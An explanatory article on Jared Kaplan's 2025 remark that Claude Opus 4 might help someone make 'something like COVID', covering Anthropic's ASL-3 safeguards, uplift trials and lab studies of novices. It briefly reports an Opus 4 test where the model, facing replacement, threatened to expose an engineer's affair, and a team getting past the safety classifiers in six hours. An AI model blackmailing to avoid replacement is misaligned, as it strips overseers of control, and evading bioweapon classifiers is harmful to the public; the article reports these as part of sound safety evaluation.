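# Jared Kaplan's 2025 remark that Claude Opus 4 might help someone make "something like COVID"

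## What Kaplan told TIME and how it was repeated

On 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released its large language model Claude Opus 4, TIME magazine published an interview with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist. Kaplan explained why Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on the new model than on any of its earlier ones. He said that one could try to "synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the ...", and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Billy Perrigo's article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, also included Kaplan's admission that Anthropic was not certain of the danger, but some of those who repeated the remark left the admission out.

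Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which sells access to a family of models called Claude that compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT. At the time of the interview, the models were earning revenue at a rate of more than $2 billion a year. Developers train such models on enormous amounts of text, including biology and medicine, so a model that can help a student work out why an experiment failed can in principle also help someone who intends harm.

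Specialists discuss that worry in terms of "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia entry about a dangerous germ gives no uplift, because anyone could look the entry up. Anthropic tested for uplift before the release, and Kaplan told Perrigo that Opus 4 had done much better than both Google search and the company's earlier models.

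### The policy behind the safeguards

Anthropic decides which safeguards a model needs under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy first published in 2023. Under the policy, the company commits not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it has protections that keep the risk acceptably low. The policy sets thresholds of ability, and the one at issue for Opus 4 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses this threshold once it can "significantly assist" people who have only a basic scientific or technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, in acquiring, making or using such weapons.

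All of Anthropic's earlier models had run under AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds safety classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. It also requires much stronger protection against theft of the model, since a thief who copied its numerical parameters could run it without safeguards. Anthropic designed both measures to protect against criminals and terrorist groups, and it told TIME that it still considered itself vulnerable to attackers with the resources of a state.

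Anthropic explained in its announcement of 22 May that a model gets the higher level of protection if it reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below one. A model can therefore be released under the same ASL-3 label either because testers found it dangerous or because they could no longer show that it wasn't. This matters more than any other feature of the policy for understanding Kaplan's remark.

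Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, writing that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed it. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under ASL-2, the company had decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter safeguards even if nobody had yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted the measures running before it had to rely on them, and it expected to need practice. Tests of Opus 4 then gave the plan a firmer basis, because the model clearly beat Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, improved more modestly, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

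### The wording of the interview

Kaplan's main claim is in the part about modelling, which he softened with "suggests" and "might". His words about COVID and flu describe only an attempt, and "You could try" claims very little on its own because it is true of nearly anything.

Perrigo's article doesn't explain what the modelling was. Kaplan probably meant not a computer simulation but what Anthropic's ASL-3 report calls threat modelling, which is working out with specialists what an attacker would have to do and where the attempt would be likely to fail. Anthropic consulted people with long experience in biosecurity, including staff of the consulting firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It concluded that the routes to biological weapons demand knowledge and skill, fail often, and usually contain at least one step where people get stuck. It also concluded that a model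 would help mostly through long, repeated exchanges, and hardly at all through single facts. It kept the specific scenarios secret to avoid encouraging anyone. If this is the modelling Kaplan meant, "might be possible" is a judgement based on expert opinion and test results, and outsiders cannot check the part based on the scenarios.

Kaplan's sentence also leaves open who "you" is. Readers have generally taken it to be an amateur, because in the sentence just before it Perrigo paraphrased Kaplan as saying that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at "advising novices on how to produce biological weapons". The word "novices" there is TIME's, but Kaplan used the idea himself later in the interview, when he defined the risk as "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", the man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The common reading is therefore fair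 to his meaning. But he was then describing the danger that Anthropic could not exclude, and he spoke of a weapon "much more destructive than would otherwise be possible", without mentioning a virus. The interview contains no outright statement that a novice could make COVID with Claude.

Kaplan qualified the remark, telling Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." He said the company felt only that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", and wanted to lean towards caution when in doubt. If further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need such strict protection, Anthropic could put it back under ASL-2. The written announcement also included this possibility, so Kaplan probably did not improvise his doubts for the interview.

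Kaplan explained the focus on pandemics by the number of people they can kill. He said that if a terrorist used most other methods, "maybe they could kill 10 people or 100 people", whereas "we just saw COVID kill millions of people". A virus that spreads from person to person causes most of its deaths without further effort by whoever released it, so a single attacker who got past the safeguards could be enough to cause a pandemic. Kaplan said that Anthropic had aimed narrowly at the worst biological weapons and was not trying to block help with every one, since some could kill people without causing a pandemic. The new classifiers at first dealt only with biological weapons, although ASL-3 nominally covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. In a post on 5 September 2025, Anthropic again said it had started with biology because of the potential consequences.

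Kaplan's argument is about how bad the worst case could be. It can justify precautions even if an attempt is very unlikely to succeed, so it doesn't show how likely success is, and Kaplan gave no estimate.

### How others repeated it

*Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Pastor's article for the technology site Xataka On, gave the fullest retelling, quoting the COVID sentence and then Kaplan's statement that Anthropic was not claiming to know. But it got two details wrong. It changed TIME's "novices" to users with "no background", a lower bar than the science degree Anthropic had in mind. It also presented the ASL-3 safeguards as Anthropic's response to an unrelated experiment, in which Opus 4, placed in a fictional company and told that another system would replace it, threatened to expose an engineer's affair. The American Bazaar, a US news site, also kept the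 qualifications, including the possible return to a lower level, but reported that Anthropic had classified the model as "a level three risk".

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on reducing large-scale risks from AI, repeated the remark without mentioning that Anthropic had not established the danger. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) has Kaplan telling TIME that "malicious actors could use Opus 4" to try to make something like COVID. That lead-in is the newsletter's own wording, but it quotes the rest of the remark accurately, including "might be possible." The item describes Opus 4 as the first model to "meet" ASL-3, which it says designates models that pose substantial risk.

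The remark then spread to campaigning. In *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons*, Debbie Coffey copied the quotation from the Center's newsletter, including the misspelling of Kaplan's first name, and followed it with an appeal from PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Her piece appeared about a week after Kaplan made the remark, and its title states as fact what he had called a possibility. Coffey seems to have worked only from the newsletter, which had already left out the doubts.

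Among the larger news organisations that covered the launch, neither Axios nor Fortune quoted Kaplan. Both led with the blackmail experiment and dealt with weapons in a few lines, which presented the safeguard level as a measure of the model's danger. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it had classed it as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'". Fortune was more accurate in reporting that the company was acting proactively and had not ruled out that ASL-2 would be enough, but its next sentence described models in the third level as ones that "meet more dangerous capability thresholds".

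Anthropic is partly responsible for this confusion. In its older description of the levels, which Pastor reproduced, ASL-3 meant systems that significantly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. In October 2024, the company redefined the levels as sets of safety measures. A journalist who relied on the older description in May 2025 would have written more or less what Axios wrote.

The most substantial early use of the interview in a policy argument came a week later on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?*, Steven Adler (2025), a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued that testing should become a legal duty because other developers would match Opus 4 within months, and one of them might release a model that anyone could download and strip of its safeguards. Adler stated correctly that Anthropic could not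 rule out significant help to relatively ordinary people. Two paragraphs later, he cited the interview and wrote that Anthropic "has now concluded that extreme harms are possible". The two statements can mean the same thing if "possible" means "not excluded", but most readers will take the second as a finding. Adler allowed that Anthropic might be mistaken, and that getting laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than the company believed, but he thought it unwise to count on either. His case for regulation doesn't need the stronger wording, since a government could reasonably require tests of any model whose danger is in doubt.

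After that, there is little record of the remark being repeated. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, based its account of language models on the developers' published assessments. For Opus 4, it cited Anthropic's report that outside testers had received more accurate and complete answers on some bioweapons topics. In July 2025, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, a bill that would require the largest AI companies to write safety plans, quoted a warning about biological threats from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Their statement, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), does not mention Kaplan.

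### First reactions to the decision

In the first days, people who follow AI safety closely argued more about whether Anthropic had behaved well than about whether Claude could help make a virus. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic had behaved well on the main point. In *Claude 4 You*, he praised the company for acting "without waiting for something glaring or a smoking gun", and argued that any competent risk manager takes precautions when they don't know whether there is a danger. He guessed that Anthropic would probably conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 and would lower the level again. He wrote that this would be the system working as intended, because he believed an organisation that never has to relax its security has set it too low to begin with.

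Mowshowitz was less happy with the details. Nine days before his post, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the model's parameters. Anthropic called the change minor. Mowshowitz doubted that it was justified and thought the timing looked terrible, as though the company had loosened the standard after finding that it would not meet it. He also passed on a report from Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, whose team had got past the new classifiers in a six-hour test. Gleave, too, presented the precaution as a belief, saying in his summary that Anthropic "thought Claude 4 could provide significant uplift to terrorists".

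The journalist Garrison Lovely made the more damaging accusation on launch day, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In the first version of the RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would never reach one level of danger without knowing how to recognise the next. Now it was releasing a model under ASL-3, and Lovely could find no public definition of ASL-4 in the current policy. He also noticed that TIME had put Perrigo's article online that morning, withdrawn it, and restored it at about the time the model became available, apparently because of a mix-up over time zones.

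An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, so that the company no longer had to define future standards in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy contains ability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was getting close to a threshold, which were still missing. He also corrected his article to note that although the main web page listing changes to the policy did not flag the dropped promise, a marked-up document linked from that page discussed it.

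Lovely was right that Anthropic had made a specific promise and abandoned it before it was due. Lovely's word "quietly" is harder to justify, because the company had documented the change seven months earlier, though in a place where few people would look. Anthropic might also have argued that it had not "reached" ASL-3 in the 2023 sense, because it had never established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require it. Lovely reported no such defence, and it would have been awkward for a company asking for credit for treating the danger as if it were real.

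The dispute bears on Kaplan's remark because his reassurance about a model that might help a terrorist depended on the policy, in which Anthropic had committed itself to adequate safeguards. Perrigo had already pointed out that the company judges its own compliance and faces no outside penalty for a breach. The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and a designated officer must propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting a trust that the company set up to hold it to its mission, but all of these people are part of Anthropic's own structure. The company has since rewritten the policy again. Under version 3, it publishes separate reports on catastrophic risk, which it expects to issue every three to six months.

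## The tests of Claude Opus 4 behind the remark

Most of the public evidence for Kaplan's claim is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report published with the model to describe its abilities and safety tests. In the test closest to Kaplan's worry, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with Claude as well. Those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had no model. But every plan contained what Anthropic calls critical failures, mistakes serious enough to make a real attempt fail.

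### The model Anthropic did not publish

None of the tests measured whether anyone could actually make a virus. Anthropic had to estimate what a better score on paper would mean for a real attacker, and it admitted that it was not sure. It wrote that its best estimates "rely on a probabilistic model", which it did not publish.

When Kaplan spoke of "our modeling", he may have meant both this model and the threat modelling, though that is an inference. The two are probably connected, because specialists would have to lay out the steps of an attack before anyone could estimate the probability of each one. He is less likely to have meant only the planning trial, which he described separately later in Perrigo's article.

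Anthropic had already mentioned the probabilistic model in the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it did not build the model specially for Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed only that it studies several bottlenecks and estimates how often people would complete the whole process with and without Claude. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the chances of success at each step. In an invented example, someone with a 50% chance at each of five steps completes all of them about 3% of the time. If an assistant raises the chance at every step to 70%, the total rises to 17%, more than five times as high, although no single step has become much easier. But if there is a sixth step that succeeds 1% of the time and the assistant can't help with it, the total stays below 1% however much the other steps improve.

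An estimate of this kind depends heavily on what the modeller believes about the hardest step, and Anthropic had little evidence about that step. It wrote that it was uncertain how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and it was funding longer studies to find out.

Uplift is also a ratio, so it can be large while the danger remains small. Five times a one-in-a-million chance is only five in a million. The card contains no estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. The summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the company's overall risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon in words, as "very low but not negligible". That rating takes the company's safeguards into account, whereas the tests of Opus 4 were mostly about what the model could do without them.

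### The planning trial

For the trial, Anthropic hired outside participants through two contracting firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, and put them in groups of eight to ten. Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, from beginning to end. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups had the internet and a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. They could use Claude's research tools and let it reason at length, but they received no hints on how to use it best. Deloitte staff then graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

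The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, compared with 42% ± 11% for participants with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for those with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7, 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. These results fit what Kaplan told TIME about the model's advantage over Google search and earlier versions of Claude.

A plan could score high and still fail, because the rubric gave credit for each correct part, while an attacker needs every essential part to be right. In the earlier trial of Sonnet 3.7, one participant, an Anthropic employee, reached 91%, but Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have led to failure. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, added that people with the Claude 4 models had made "substantially fewer" critical failures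 than the control group. Anthropic called the trial an imperfect proxy, but thought it made it plausible that a model could help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does.

### Why 2.53 was not low enough

Before testing Opus 4, Anthropic had decided that it would consider the risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8× or less, and that it expected "significant additional risk" at 5× or more. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, below the lower threshold, but Anthropic wrote that this was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the model needing ASL-3.

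Part of the reason is that most of the tests were meant to rule danger out. If people can't produce a decent plan with a model's help, the model is unlikely to help them carry one out. If they can, the danger can't be ruled out this way, but it hasn't been proven either. To show that a model had definitely crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed harder and more realistic trials, and for Opus 4 it prioritized tests that could rule danger out.

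Anthropic had originally derived its thresholds for a "real-world" trial, in which participants would also need materials, practical skill and persistence. It applied similar figures to the written trial and called this conservative, presumably because it expected Claude to help less with a real attempt than with a written plan. That is a reasonable guess, but a model that is good at explaining why an experiment failed could be more useful for laboratory work than for writing a plan.

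The margin was also very small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's 63% would have been an uplift of almost 2.9×. Changes in marking could matter just as much. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Sonnet 3.7, but the figure fell to 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric.

With so few participants, chance could easily have moved the result across a threshold. If both averages are taken at the extremes of their ± ranges, the uplift for Opus 4 could be as low as 1.3× (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3× (76 divided by 12), a range that includes both thresholds. This bound is crude because it assumes that both averages were off by the full amount in opposite directions. In its account of the trial, Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± means. If it describes how much individual participants differed, the averages are more reliable than the crude bound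 implies. For groups of nine, allowing each average to be off by two standard errors, a common allowance for chance, would then give an uplift of roughly 1.6× to 4.4×. In that case, the trial is evidence against an uplift of 5× but cannot distinguish 2.53× from 2.8×. It is much better evidence that Opus 4 helped at all, because the ranges for the two groups do not overlap.

The same calculation gives roughly 1.0× to 3.0× for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, so the trial by itself did not clear that model either. Anthropic had also given the participants an early version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the finished one, though it did not expect further testing to change its decision. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected that Anthropic never explained how it had concluded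 that Sonnet 4 was safe. Anthropic had repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

### The threshold that nobody could reach

The upper threshold, an uplift of 5×, may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If 100% is the highest possible score, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg could not tell whether the threshold was a mistake.

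Anthropic also expressed the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. The natural reading is a gain of 80 percentage points over the control group, which would require a score of 105% if the control group scored 25%. Ho and Berg suggested dividing the gain by the assisted group's score. On that definition, 0.8 is equivalent to 5×, because the control group's score would be a fifth of the assisted group's, and a control score of 25% would still require an impossible 125%.

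A better explanation may be in the card for Sonnet 3.7, where Anthropic had committed in advance to treating an average of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of ASL-3 abilities. If "raw uplift" is a careless name for that average, the threshold is at least reachable, and Opus 4 was 17 points short of it. The 5× figure makes more sense in the real-world trial for which Anthropic devised it, since unaided novices would presumably succeed far less than 25% of the time.

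Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for the planning trial "absurd". That criticism is fair for the 5× threshold as printed, but less fair for the 2.8× threshold, which a model could exceed and which was the one that mattered for ruling out danger. Anthropic's caution over Opus 4 doesn't depend on the 5× threshold.

### The other tests

Anthropic also relied on other tests, some of which had more worrying results than the trial. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning the models and trying to get help with weapons development. They reported "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, but found that it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

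On two long virology tasks, in which the model worked through a series of steps by itself, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.720. Anthropic had said that a score below 0.5 would rule out ASL-3 abilities and a score above 0.8 would be positive evidence for them. The 0.83 passed the upper threshold and is the published result that comes closest to showing that Opus 4 was dangerous as the policy defines it. Anthropic wrote only that the scores increased its level of concern.

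The 0.83 was the best of five attempts, and it may overstate the model's usefulness to a novice, who might not be able to tell which of five different answers was right. Anthropic made the same point about a separate set of questions on unusual biological engineering. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on those questions but reached 0.81 when only the best of its 30 answers counted, and Anthropic considered the average closer to an attacker's situation. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation.

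Knowledge tests were less informative. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access and questions in their own specialities. Opus 4 beat them, but so had Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic declared the test "saturated", meaning that it could no longer distinguish between models. Ho and Berg thought this was probably an error, since the highest score at the time, 43.8% by OpenAI's o3, left plenty of room for improvement. Either way, Anthropic could not use the test to rule out danger from a stronger model, because the previous one had already passed it.

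Opus 4 gave better answers than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. This was well below the 27 that would have caused concern, and no improvement on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had little confidence in this result because people marked the answers by hand. It reported Sonnet 3.7's score as 17 in that model's system card and 18 in the card for Opus 4. No model completed a task that involved getting around the checks that DNA manufacturers make on orders.

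Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up, which concerns help for state weapons programmes and includes the design of new weapons. An outside specialist tested Opus 4 for two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 in this respect. The tests described above are relevant to Kaplan's phrase "a more dangerous version of the flu" if he meant an existing strain. If he meant a virus that someone would have to make more dangerous, the card gives him less support, since Anthropic found Opus 4 still far from being able to help much with new biological threats.

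### What the tests left out

Ho and Berg compared the biological testing of eight AI companies and found Anthropic's the most thorough, with ten different tests for Opus 4. But they thought outsiders could do little more than trust the results. For example, Anthropic kept the grading rubric secret, so nobody else can tell what a plan had to contain to earn 63%. Some secrecy is sensible, because a good rubric for a weapons plan would itself help an attacker, but that doesn't justify leaving out harmless facts such as the highest possible score.

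Ho and Berg also doubted that tests done on a screen could answer the people most sceptical of the danger. Writing a plan requires neither a laboratory nor the manual skill that comes from doing experiments, and virologists had pointed out that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg weren't sure how much weight these objections deserved. They suspected that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, and many people already have access to laboratories.

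Overall, they did not find strong evidence in the companies' tests that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought the danger plausible, so they judged Anthropic "largely justified" in switching on ASL-3. Their judgment supports the precaution and the cautious version of Kaplan's remark, but not the people who repeated the remark as if it were a finding.

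The same reasoning applies to models that nobody had tested in this way. According to *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, only Anthropic had run a trial of this kind, although Ho and Berg noted that OpenAI and Meta had run trials on older models. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but they could not know how people would have done with it in Anthropic's trial. Kaplan warned about Claude because his company had tested it, so his warning is not evidence that competing models were safer.

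## The laboratory trial in which novices could use Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's planning trial, which produced the 2.53× result, involved no laboratory work. Five weeks after the release of Opus 4, 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began attempting comparable work in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, gave all of them internet access and gave half of them Opus 4 and other leading models as well. After eight weeks, four of the 77 people with AI had completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

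Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the trial's results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial comes closer to testing Kaplan's remark than any other public experiment, although it tested several companies' models together and no participant handled a dangerous virus.

### The people and the tasks

The tasks modelled "reverse genetics", the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They began with a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and ended with an exercise in measuring RNA. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and getting cells to produce virus particles. The virus was a harmless stand-in that cannot multiply by itself.

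No participant had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects and about a third in other sciences or engineering. They therefore resembled the people with a basic technical background described in Anthropic's policy. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots before Active Site randomly assigned them to groups.

The control group could search the web, watch YouTube and read discussion forums, but not post questions. The other group could also use Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, all without safety classifiers. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were added when they came out that August. Participants switched between models as they liked, so the trial can't show how much Claude in particular helped.

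Active Site gave the participants goals but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions, as many attempts as they wanted, and an inventory of materials that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### Why four against five settles little

Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main measure would be completion of all three core tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more completions in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

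The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. When planning it, Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Given the control group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten completions with AI instead of five. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. The trial would probably have detected a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

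The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, lists the success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

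The largest gap was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3% (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time. The result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold, even though Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit and is easier to pass than the more common two-sided test. The gap was wider and met the threshold among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but leaving out people who drop out can distort a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

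The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few successful people can raise a group's numbers at every step.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and success at the core sequence as a whole by 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Some benefit is therefore likely, though far from certain, and a very large average benefit is unlikely.

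All of these intervals end below Anthropic's 2.8× threshold for acceptable risk. At face value, the trial would have given Anthropic a better reason to rule out danger than its own tests did. But the threshold was for a trial in which people would also have to obtain their materials. The results also describe the average novice, whereas an attack needs only one unusually capable person.

### What the trial left out

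Active Site provided the laboratory and supplies that a real attacker would have to obtain unnoticed. It also simplified some of the work, especially the cloning, and participants did the tasks separately without combining them into a single project. The stand-in virus is generally easier to make than influenza. The nine people who finished showed real skill for beginners, but their results did not establish that they could make something like COVID.

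Other conditions made the work harder than it would be for an attacker. Participants worked half-days for eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home and were not allowed to ask anyone for help. An attacker might spend a year on the project and be much more motivated than the participants, who earned an hourly wage and a bonus.

Some participants may also have used the models badly. A trial co-author, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pointed out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model might have diagnosed a failing experiment from one. The co-author thought the trial might understate what models can do for people who learn to use them well, but still concluded that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. However, Hong and colleagues found that heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light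 users.

### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the trial's results were out. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were too high, and the forecast for the AI group was about five times the actual result.

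Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, a small group, predicted 30% and 40%. They expected AI to raise success by only about a third, which is close to the pooled estimate for the core sequence. Their main error was overestimating how well beginners would do without AI.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%, though almost half of them didn't change their answer. If a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%. Their estimate would rise less than fivefold, presumably because they think many other things have to happen before an outbreak. They did not expect such a large gain in the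 laboratory soon, and their median forecast for the AI group's success rate in a 2026 repeat was 7%.

### Smaller trials and a test on screen

Two earlier laboratory trials were too small to be conclusive. In 2024, Anthropic asked eight people to carry out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no benefit from using Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing, might be less of an obstacle than many had supposed.

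Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. This was almost certainly Active Site's trial, which the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded. Active Site consulted its funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the other pilot, which took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the AI group's total was four. The paper gives the control group's total as three,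 but its description of the attempts adds up to two. Even without this discrepancy, the totals would be hard to interpret because staff helped people who got stuck. In preparatory sessions, another version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times, which is still a far larger effect than any Active Site saw.

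On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had also used, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, higher than expert virologists, while novices without it averaged 5.1%. The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Opus 4 contributed little to the result because it was released halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it.

AI gave participants no advantage on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because they had given everyone the most important scientific paper. If so, the models helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source, and they help less when a novice already has it. The result on this task is less reliable than the others because of an omission in the instructions.

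Most of the forecasters expected more from the laboratory, as would anyone who had seen only the screen results. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns against that kind of inference. Batalis points out that a model's ability to spot errors planted in a written procedure is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

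### Bad advice as well as clumsy hands

The obvious explanation for the gap is that a chatbot can't teach manual skills. Active Site's results partly support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and a video can show a technique that is awkward to describe.

The results across the tasks fit the explanation less well. Cell culture depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and AI seemed to help most there. AI did worst in molecular cloning, which starts with working out which pieces of DNA belong together, a problem people can solve entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got sequences and materials wrong. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the control group but was no more likely to order the right things.

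In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a closer look at that task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who ordered any materials had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them produced the right DNA, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

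But many of the 56 had ordered the right pieces along with others, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had the wrong pieces and another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. Those 31 could not have succeeded however skilled they were. Twelve of the remaining 29 succeeded, which is 41%, about twice the rate based on the original count.

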